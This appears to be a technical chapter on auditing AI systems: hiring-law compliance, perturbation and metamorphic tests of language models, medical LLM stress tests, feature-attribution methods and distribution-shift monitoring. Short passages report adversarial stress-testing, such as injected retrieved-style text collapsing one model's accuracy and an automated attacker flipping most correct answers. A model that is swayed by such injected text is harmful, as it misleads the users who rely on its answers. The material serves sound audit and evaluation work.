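In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the required notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers judge for themselves whether it covers their tools. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

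Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of these, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and 83% reported missing race or sex data for some applicants. Under the extreme assumption about missing applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others. About one in six reports used test data instead of real decisions, which the rule allows when there are too few real decisions to analyse. In some of these, the auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results had no clear connection to how the tool treats applicants.

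The city has done little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one. The department has since agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits itself. The department also has a larger budget, more staff and a new data-analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now.

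## Perturbation tests: measuring sensitivity to small changes

A perturbation test changes an input slightly and measures how the output responds. A spelling mistake can lead a screener to reject an applicant, just as a name can, and selection rates will not show this if every group makes spelling mistakes equally often. Some changes should not affect the decision, such as a typo, a different order of sections or a sentence about the applicant's dog. Others should, such as deleting a licence that the job requires. An auditor needs to try both kinds, because a screener that rejects everybody would pass every test of the first kind.

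*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) traces the use of harmless changes to test language technology back to CheckList, a 2020 set of behavioural tests, and to later work on school mathematics. In one 2024 experiment, adding a single clause that only seemed relevant cut accuracy by up to 65%. That figure describes the models of that time, and models have since become much better at mathematics.

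### Finding errors without an answer key

An auditor can sometimes see that two answers cannot both be right without knowing which is wrong. Software testers have used this idea since 1998 under the name metamorphic testing. A metamorphic relation is a rule of the form

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

A tester can specify how a system's outputs must be related when two inputs are related in a particular way. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same result for x and −x. The tester can check this without knowing the correct result for either input.

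*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. GPT-4 answered "neutral" for one wording and "entailment" for a paraphrase, so at least one answer was wrong. The paper collects 191 relations from 44 articles, each a rule for how a model's output should respond to a change in its input. Most require the same answer after a harmless change, and many others require a different answer after a change such as an added negation. Some specify a direction. For example, adding a positive sentence to a film review should make its sentiment score more positive.

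They then ran 561,267 tests of 36 relations on GPT-4 and two open-weight models, and 18% of the tests broke the relation. The rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. When they read 967 of the violations, they found that only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input, such as a program misspelling "capital" as "apitpul" and making the question unreadable. In other cases both answers were acceptable. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the task. Replacing "great" with "superb" keeps the meaning of most sentences but might reasonably raise a sentiment score.

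Cho and colleagues also reran the tests behind all 99,099 violations nine times. About 28% of the violations recurred in every run, but nearly 40% appeared in five or fewer of the ten runs. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That is fair for an average over half a million tests, but an auditor who wants to report a particular violation should rerun its test first.

### Separating an effect from random variation

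As with a name swap, a different answer after a misspelling may be only random variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this variation. With identical prompts and the temperature at zero, the number of distinct answers from GPT-4o-mini was about 24% of the number of runs. With altered prompts, it was 57%. Many of the answers differed only in wording, but comparing one answer with another cannot separate the effect of the alteration from random variation.

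Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, therefore compare two sets of answers. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, has four steps:

1. Sample k answers to the original prompt, y₁ to y_k, and k answers to the changed prompt, y′₁ to y′_k.
2. Calculate the similarity s of every pair of answers to the original prompt. Call this set of numbers P₀. Then calculate the similarity of every original answer to every answer to the changed prompt, and call this set P₁.
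3. Measure how far apart P₀ and P₁ are. If the change had no effect, answers should resemble each other as much across the two prompts as they do within the original one.
4. Pool all 2k answers, deal them at random into two new sets of k, and repeat steps 2 and 3. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the distance is at least as large as the real one.

For similarity, Rauba and colleagues convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and take the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For distance, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

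JSD(P₀, P₁) = ½ KL(P₀ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P₁ ‖ M),

where M is the average of the two distributions and KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log(P/M) over P. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

The shuffling works because, if the change had no effect, all 2k answers come from the same source and the labels "original" and "changed" are arbitrary. The test must shuffle whole answers rather than similarity scores, because each answer contributes to several scores. Shuffling needs no further queries, which are usually the main cost.

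### A worked example

An auditor describes a heart patient to a chatbot four times, then four more times with "cholesterol" misspelled. For simplicity, each answer recommends either a statin (S) or only lifestyle changes (L). The similarity of two answers is 1 if they agree and 0 if they do not.

- Original prompt: S, S, S, S
- Misspelled prompt: S, L, L, L

All six pairs of original answers agree. Of the 16 pairs across the two prompts, four agree, or 25%. The average distribution M has 62.5% agreement, so the divergence is

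½ log₂(1/0.625) + ½ [0.25 log₂(0.25/0.625) + 0.75 log₂(0.75/0.375)] ≈ 0.55.

There are 70 ways to deal eight answers into two sets of four, few enough to list in full:

| L answers dealt into the "original" set | Number of ways | Agreement within that set | Agreement across sets | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the real result) | 5 | 100% | 25% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 30 | 33% | 50% | 0.02 |
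| 3 | 5 | 50% | 25% | 0.05 |

Five of the 70 divisions give a divergence as large as the real one, so the p-value is 5/70 ≈ 0.07. Although the chatbot recommended a statin every time for one spelling and once in four for the other, the result misses the usual 5% threshold. One more answer on each side (five S against one S and four L) would lower the p-value to 6/252 ≈ 0.02. With larger samples the auditor cannot list every division, so Rauba and colleagues draw B random ones and calculate the p-value as (1 + the number at least as extreme) / (1 + B).

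The test in this example can also miss a large change. If the original answers were evenly split between S and L, every answer to the misspelled prompt would agree with exactly half of them, whatever it recommended. In a large sample, the original answers would also agree with each other about 50% of the time, so the divergence would be close to zero even if the misspelling made the chatbot recommend a statin every time. Repeating the test with the two prompts exchanged would reveal the change. When a system chooses from a short list of decisions, as a résumé screener does, the auditor can avoid the problem by comparing the share of each decision directly, so similarity scores are useful mainly for free text.

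### Personas and heart patients

Rauba and colleagues first tried the method on role-playing instructions. Before a healthcare question, they added "Act as a doctor" or the same instruction with one of seven other roles. They expected the answers to stay the same for the four medical roles and to change for the other four (comedian, robot from the future, conference reviewer and child).

| Model | Medical roles with a significant effect | Other roles with a significant effect |
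|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

They conclude that larger models react more sensibly than smaller ones. Gemma-2-9B fits that conclusion, since its results were the reverse of what they expected, but the small Llama model did as well as GPT-3.5. The size of the divergence is hard to interpret by itself, because two finite samples differ somewhat even when nothing has changed. GPT-4's score of 0.22 for the doctor role, for example, was not statistically significant.

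The result also depends on the embedding. No medical role had a significant effect on GPT-3.5 with the embedding that Rauba and colleagues used for most experiments, but all eight roles did with three alternatives, including "doctor" at p < 0.001. They emphasise that the child and comedian roles had the largest effects with each alternative, but for the medical roles, the answer to the audit question "does this instruction change the output?" changed from no to yes. An auditor who chose the embedding after seeing the results could report either answer. The choice of distance measure matters too, since the doctor role was significant under three of the six that Rauba and colleagues tried.

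This is partly a familiar problem with significance tests, which can detect differences too small to matter. "Act as a doctor" probably does change the wording a little, and a sensitive enough embedding will detect that even if the medical advice stays the same. The test may also miss real changes. None of the eight roles had a significant effect in prompts of 800 tokens (word fragments) or more, so a non-significant result on a long prompt may mean only that the test could not detect the change.

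Their cardiovascular experiment is closer to a real audit because it uses both kinds of change. The prompts described a patient's age, weight, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and so on, and asked what British guidelines recommend. Control changes, such as a new name, should not alter the advice. Target changes, such as a cholesterol reading or diabetes diagnosis that moves the patient into a different risk level, should. For each threshold α, they calculated

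- the share of control changes with p < α, which should be low;
- the share of target changes with p < α, which should be high.

Plotting one share against the other for every α gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 if the test separates the two kinds of change perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. The best model depended on how many reactions to irrelevant changes the user would tolerate: Phi-3 came first at a limit of 1% and Mistral-7B at 5%. The share of control changes flagged, which Rauba and colleagues call a false-positive rate, includes both false alarms by the test and real reactions by the model to a patient's name. Only the reactions are the model's fault. The researchers recommend using the area only to compare systems on the same cases.

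### Accuracy before and after

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent medical study, adds a comparison with doctors. It collected 226,191 answers from five language models to 6,232 patient descriptions. The models decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or referral. GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions in up to four ways, by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the tone more colourful, or making the tone more uncertain. Ten physicians judged a subset of the same descriptions, with three physicians per description and none seeing two versions of one case. The physicians' majority answer for the original version counted as correct.

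GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the original descriptions, and the physicians 90.5%. A more colourful tone cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, to about 82%, and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9 points. Tone mattered more than gender for GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen. Most of the models already recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewriting often made this worse.

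A dramatic description might, of course, give a doctor reason to worry. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the four kinds of rewriting, in percentage points:

| | Overall | Test or referral | See a clinician | Manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
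| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.5 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.6 | −6.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −15.6 | −16.3 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −19.5 | −12.5 | −0.7 |

The physicians' row is a weak benchmark, because selecting cases on which their majority did not change guarantees that they look stable. The differences between the models are more informative. MedGemma had the lowest accuracy on the original descriptions but lost the least accuracy, so ranking the models by their original accuracy would not have predicted their ranking by stability. All five models are older, and newer ones may do better.

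*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested some newer models, though on far fewer cases. In one set of 40, the patient contradicted the objective findings, for example by denying any drinking when blood tests pointed to alcohol-related liver damage. Shen and colleagues counted how often each model abandoned a diagnosis it had got right without the contradiction. GPT-5 did so in 27% of cases, Qwen3-Max in 15%, Gemini 3 Pro in 10% and DeepSeek in 6%. GPT-5's figure reflects nine reversals, and its 95% interval runs from about 15% to 44%. Some of these reversals may also be random variation, which the researchers could have measured by sending each unchanged case twice.

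The kind of change matters at least as much as the model. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), misleading content cut the accuracy of small models by about 7 to 8 points, while rewriting the questions in lay language cut it by less than 2. The timing of the change also matters. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025), models coped fairly well with changes to a single question, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 91.2% to 13.5% when a follow-up message added text in the style of a retrieved document.

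### What a stable result leaves open

Summarising a system's robustness in one number is a problem because the result depends on which changes the auditor chooses. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, gave 16 models questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Telling the models that more than one option could be correct lowered the median score from 86% to 80%. But when an automated attacker chose the changes in response to each model's answers, a median of 94% of initially correct answers became wrong. The first test measured how the models cope with one fixed change, while the attacker searched for the worst case.

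A system can also give stable answers that are wrong. In about 27% of Cho and colleagues' tests, the metamorphic relation held even though the original answer was wrong. These cases made up nearly three-quarters of all tests with a wrong original answer, so checking consistency alone would have missed most of those errors. Similarly, a screener that always rejects applicants with an employment gap will pass every typo test, however unfair that rule is.

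A compressed version of a Qwen model was both accurate and stable at deciding which medical problem was most urgent. It got 39 of 40 cases right at the start and changed only one of them under pressure. It was weak at picking out relevant details from a rambling description, where its score fell by 60%. Shen and colleagues describe the model as so impaired that its low flip rate was meaningless, but that goes too far for the urgency task. The result is better evidence that stability on one task is a poor guide to performance on another.

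Finally, a test covers only the inputs the auditor tried. If the auditor samples résumés and typos at random, the zero-failure bound extends the result to the résumé pool and typo generator they came from, but no further. Randomised smoothing can guarantee more, but only by altering the system.

### Writing a claim that an auditor can check

"The screener is robust to typos" leaves out nearly everything that would decide whether it is true. Owotogbe and colleagues drew up 44 requirements for robustness audits from 74 earlier studies and a survey of 128 practitioners. Besides the system, behaviour, conditions and criterion, they want an audit to state what it excludes and why, how it measured the result, which version and settings of each tool it used, and what would trigger a new assessment. The practitioners largely agreed with the list, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow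 it reach better conclusions. Applied to the résumé screener, it might produce this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3 of the screener, with the employer's own prompt, filters and cut-off score |
| Behaviour | The decision to shortlist or reject stays the same |
| Conditions | Two keyboard typos per résumé, placed at random by a named program, in résumés drawn at random from this year's warehouse applicants |
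| Exclusions | Typos in the names of licences, which a human reader might also fail to recognise |
| Measure | Share of résumés whose decision changes, reported next to the share that changes when the auditor sends the same résumé twice |
| Criterion | Fewer than 1% of decisions change, with 95% confidence |
| Opposite check | Deleting a required licence turns at least 95% of shortlisted applicants into rejected ones |
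| New assessment | After any change to the model, the prompt or the kind of job |

The criterion determines how many résumés the test needs. About 300 are enough if no decision changes, and about 630 if two do. If the screener changes 2% of its decisions when it receives an identical résumé, it will fail even if the typos have no effect, and the employer will need to fix that inconsistency instead.

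Owotogbe and colleagues add two requirements. An audit should check whether a measure that improves robustness has made something else worse. For example, a spelling corrector placed in front of the screener might remove the effect of typos but also turn unfamiliar surnames into common words. The audit should also list the outside services the system depends on. If the vendor rents its language model from another company, that company could change the model without telling the employer, and the claim would then no longer describe the system in use.

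## Explaining single decisions by varying their inputs

Perturbation tests measure how a system behaves across many inputs, but a rejected applicant usually wants to know the reason for one decision. An auditor who can only query the system can investigate that decision by changing parts of the application and comparing the outputs. Some methods use these outputs to compute an attribution, which assigns a number to each feature of the application. Others look for a change that would have reversed the decision.

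Suppose the résumé screener gives each applicant a rejection score between 0 and 1 and rejects anyone who scores above 0.55. A 55-year-old applicant with a gap in his employment history scores 0.60.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the system near one case with a simple formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

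1. Make many altered copies of the application, each with some features removed or replaced.
2. Send every copy z to the system and record its score f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original application x. The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …, where z′ᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps feature i and 0 if it does not.

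The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

where Ω penalises complexity, for example by limiting the number of features. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the explanation. If the system is far from linear even close to the case, no linear model will describe it well, though the auditor can measure how badly the model fits.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define the attribution of feature i as

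φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where F is the set of all features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In the usual approximation, v(S) is the average score when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the rest come from a comparison group, called the background. The second bracket is the feature's marginal contribution, the change in score when it joins S. The first is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

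Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that add up one number per feature, only this method meets three conditions. The attributions must account for the whole score, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the result is unique only once someone has decided what an absent feature means.

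### A feature that matters and gets zero

To keep the arithmetic short, let the background be a single applicant, aged 30 and with no employment gap. The screener gives these scores:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 55 |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Gap | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With two features there are two orderings, so each attribution is the average of two marginal contributions:

φ(gap) = ½ [(0.50 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.30)] = 0.20

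φ(age) = ½ [(0.30 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.50)] = 0.

Together they account for the difference between 0.60 and the background score of 0.40. Yet if the applicant had the same gap but were 30, he would have scored 0.50 and the screener would have shortlisted him. His age lowers the score if he has no gap and raises it if he has one, and the two effects cancel.

The result also depends on choices that an audit report could easily omit:

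| Method | Gap | Age |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, explaining the score | 0.20 | 0 |
| SHAP, explaining the decision (rejected = 1, shortlisted = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LIME, all four versions weighted equally | 0.20 | 0 |
| LIME, weight halved for each changed feature | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| LIME, almost all weight on the closest versions | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Every row is a correct calculation from the same four scores.

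*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that is relevant to a prediction and non-zero for one that is irrelevant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader result about SHAP and similar methods. If the type of model is flexible enough, as most neural networks are, two models can have identical attributions for an applicant but respond in opposite ways to a small change in one feature. Someone who sees only the attributions therefore cannot be sure of doing better than a random guess about whether raising that feature would raise the score.

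That theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often attributions mislead in practice. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that attributions failed on average in experiments with eight standard datasets.

### Explanations that change or disagree

SHAP has to consider 2ᵈ combinations of d features, or more than a million for 20 features, so auditors usually rely on samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same trained models and the same people, drawing a new background of 100 records each time. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the leading feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. The problem was much smaller on a German credit dataset, where the usual leading feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. Even there, one applicant's top three reasons were the credit amount, existing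 credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in another.

The attributions changed only slightly, and a common measure of the distance between them flagged almost no cases. Their order still changed, probably because several features had nearly equal attributions. Replacing the random background with a small set of typical records made the runs agree more. On the large credit dataset, however, 78% to 90% of these steadier explanations had a top three that differed from the full-background result by more than the researchers' reference level. Agreement between runs is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is right.

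Explanations can also change when a model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated and a model could rely on either, no ranking of the features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable attributions. They recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties, which an outside auditor cannot do without the training data and procedure. They also call audits that use SHAP to look for proxy discrimination "provably unreliable" when features are correlated. That claim is too strong for a dispute about one decision, because two retrained models may actually use different features, and only the model that rejected the applicant matters to him. The objection does apply when a company presents one model's explanation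 as a lasting fact about its screener.

Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied four methods to a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. SHAP and LIME, the two that need only queries to the model, both scored the patient's glucose level as evidence for diabetes. LIME also scored body mass index as evidence for diabetes, but SHAP scored it as evidence against.

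Artificial inputs are one possible cause. SHAP's usual approximation treats features as independent, so it may combine one person's age with another's work history and test the screener on a 30-year-old with 30 years of experience. The screener's training data may include no such applicant, so its output could be arbitrary, but that output still counts towards the explanation. Rawal and colleagues argue that the quality of an explanation should depend only on how the model treats realistic cases.

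### The smallest change that reverses a decision

A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what would have led to a different result, such as "with six more months of experience, you would have been shortlisted". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss how such explanations could help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one in future. In its simplest form, the search is for the altered application x′ that

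minimises D(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ 0.55,

for the screener's cut-off of 0.55. Many altered applications may satisfy the condition, and which one is closest depends on how the auditor measures distance. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000, whose loan application a model rejects. Any of these changes would get it approved:

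| Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.04 |
| €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.50 |
| €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.02 |
| €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.47 |
| €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.80 |

The first row changes the fewest features and shows that gender can affect the outcome. The third is closest by rescaled distance and leaves gender out. A lender that wanted to hide the role of gender could look at all five rows, pick the third and then say that it always uses that measure.

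Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could catch this kind of selection, using census records and a search program that tries random changes. Their imaginary company suppressed any explanation that involved sex, relationship or marital status. When the company disclosed its whole procedure and claimed to report the closest counterfactual, rerunning the procedure for ten people exposed the suppression. When it claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, checking ten people revealed nothing, but among 100 people, eight of the reported explanations were worse than the best one available.

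Detecting selection became much harder without the random seeds, which make a run repeatable. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 people. In 25 pairs, the censored explanations needed fewer changes than the uncensored ones, so explanation quality was a poor sign of selection. They consider detection infeasible under almost all realistic conditions when an auditor has only the explanations. Even an exact reproduction cannot rule out that the company tried several procedures and disclosed the most flattering one. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the procedure and seeds in advance.

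These results concern explanations that the company chooses. An auditor who can query the system can run a separate search, starting with the protected characteristics.

Language models can propose counterfactuals for their own decisions, but an auditor should check these too. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models judged people's incomes, then suggested changes meant to alter the judgement. About 97% of the suggestions worked when the models could make changes of any size, but only 36% did when the prompt asked for the smallest change. Across all the datasets, the models found the smallest valid change about 15% of the time. Newer models may do better, although the more capable models in the experiment had no clear advantage.

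### Detecting misleading explanations

A company can build a system that discriminates but produces innocent-looking explanations. Rawal and colleagues developed a check called AXE for this problem. It takes the features ranked most important in an explanation, finds real cases that are similar in those features, and tests whether the system's decisions on them predict its decision on the case being explained. If race determined the decision, people of the same race should have received the same decision more often than people who share some irrelevant feature.

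In tests on ten manipulated models built from three credit and criminal-justice datasets, AXE always scored the true explanation above the false ones. Two older measures track how the output changes when the supposedly important or unimportant features are altered. One failed three of the ten tests and the other failed seven. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) reports the same ten results, so it is not an independent replication.

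The cases behind the perfect score were fairly easy because each model based its real decisions on a single protected feature. A postcode that closely tracked race would predict the decisions almost as well as race itself, so the two would be hard to tell apart using AXE. The ten tests also included no honest models, so they provide no false-positive rate.

Combining explanation methods has had more limited success. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiplied each feature's LIME and SHAP values. The product resisted manipulation better than either method alone, but it also became unreliable as the manipulation improved. They did not test it against a system designed to fool the combination.

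### Evidence or a lead

Attributions can show auditors where to look for a problem. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME pointed to the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The researchers then established the problem by checking the training data, where the word appeared in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

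An attribution of zero is much less useful, because it doesn't prove that the system ignores the feature. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further, arguing that explanations produced after the fact are structurally unable to certify that a model's reasoning is fair. The theorems and the unstable results support their claim about certification, but an auditor who can query the system has a better option than reading attributions.

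Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. For the rejected 55-year-old, that might be whether changing only his age would have changed the decision. The auditor can resubmit his application with every age from 18 to 70, which takes 53 queries. By comparison, Ribeiro and colleagues' timing example for LIME used 5,000 altered copies, and one SHAP run with Hwang and colleagues' settings could take about 100,000 queries for a single applicant.

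If the screener shortlists the applicant at 30 and rejects him at 55, and repeated queries give the same results, the two decisions are audit evidence that his age made a difference to this version of the screener, even if LIME or SHAP reported otherwise. The auditor should also adjust graduation and employment dates where necessary, since testing a 30-year-old with 30 years of experience would prove little, and should disclose those adjustments because they could affect the score themselves. If changing his age never changes the decision, age alone did not cause this rejection, though it might have done so in combination with something else. Neither result shows how often age affects other applicants, which requires a counterfactual test on a sample of them.

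## Monitoring when the people or conditions change

An audit finding applies to the people and conditions the auditor tested, so it can go out of date when these change, even if the provider has not changed the model. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it now receives. For example, a résumé screener that worked well on last year's warehouse applicants may do worse after a nearby factory closes and hundreds of machinists apply.

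An auditor cannot detect this kind of shift by resending a fixed set of queries, so they need records of what real users send and, ideally, of what happened to those users afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, since hospitals keep detailed records and often learn whether a prediction was right. Employers, by contrast, rarely find out how well a rejected applicant would have done.

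### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x be the data the system receives about a patient and y the true answer, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The joint distribution of x and y is p(x) × p(y|x), or equivalently p(y) × p(x|y), and each type of shift changes one of these factors.

- **Covariate shift** changes p(x) but not p(y|x). An urban hospital buys several rural clinics, and its patients become older on average. A patient with a given age, symptoms and test results is still as likely to be ill as before.
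- **Label shift** changes p(y) but not p(x|y). Pneumonia becomes more common in winter but looks the same on an X-ray.
- **Concept shift** changes p(y|x). Once many people take statins, patients with the same recorded risk factors have fewer heart attacks, so an older model overestimates their risk.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), the source of the clinic and statin examples, groups shifts by cause instead: changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. A routine update to a hospital's record software, for example, can change the definition of a variable, so the model receives wrong inputs even though the patients haven't changed. A real shift can also combine types. One X-ray model in the paper's list did poorly at hospitals where both the rate and the kinds of pneumonia were different.

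### Detecting a change in the inputs

The simplest detectors compare one feature at a time. Suppose a hospital's patients had these ages:

| | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| This year | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

The share of patients under 40 fell from 30% to 20%, and the share under 65 from 70% to 60%, so D is at least 0.10. With n patients in each year, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) by chance only 5% of the time. That threshold is 0.14 for 200 patients and 0.02 for 10,000. A small clinic could therefore miss this change, and a large hospital would get alerts about changes too small to matter.

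The population stability index, which lenders have long used to monitor credit scores, measures the size of the change instead:

PSI = Σ (newᵢ − oldᵢ) × ln(newᵢ / oldᵢ),

where the sum runs over the groups. Here it is 0.041 + 0 + 0.029 ≈ 0.07. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. The rule ignores sample size. With ten groups and only 100 patients in each period, the index averages about 0.18 when nothing has changed.

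Testing features separately also misses changes in how they go together. Fever and a high white-cell count could each stay as common as before but stop occurring in the same patients. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it compares whole patients. It starts with a measure of similarity between two patients, usually

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ),

which is 1 for identical patients and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

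MMD² = average k among old patients + average k among new patients − 2 × average k between old and new.

If the two groups come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. The auditor gets a p-value by shuffling the labels "old" and "new", as in Rauba and colleagues' test of changed prompts. The amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size because the method compares every pair of patients.

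An auditor can also train a classifier on half the data to tell old records from new ones, then test it on the other half. If the distributions are the same, the classifier should do no better than chance. With equal numbers of old and new records, it would get 540 or more out of 1,000 right by chance less than 1% of the time. The classifier also ranks the records by how new they look, so a doctor can read the most unusual ones and perhaps see what has changed.

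In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these approaches on two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects. They changed the data in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing most examples of one digit, and counted how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level. One method ran the per-feature test on the outputs of an ordinary image classifier, so it needed only the model's scores.

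| Share of shifts detected, by number of new images | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on every pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the model's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing model outputs worked well, which helps auditors because they can often get stored scores more easily than full medical records. Per-feature tests did about as well as MMD overall, even with a strict correction for running many tests. But every method needed a lot of data to detect subtle changes. With 10,000 images, the output test detected slight noise only 10% of the time. These experiments used artificial changes to small images, so the ranking of the methods may well be different for hospital records.

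Some of the shifts did no harm. When Rabanser and colleagues tested a model on photographs of objects from new angles, the detectors flagged the change but the model's accuracy did not fall. They also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the sixes lean differently (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰). To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, they checked the model's answers on the images that the old-versus-new classifier rated most likely to be new. This worked in their experiments and needed few labels, though accuracy on those images may be lower than accuracy overall.

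They left open how to test a continuous stream of data. Anytime-valid tests, such as Chugg and colleagues' betting method, have since become one way to do this. Other researchers have tried to estimate accuracy itself without labels, often from the model's confidence in its predictions. These estimates all depend on an assumption that can't be confirmed from the unlabelled data.

### Why inputs alone cannot reveal accuracy

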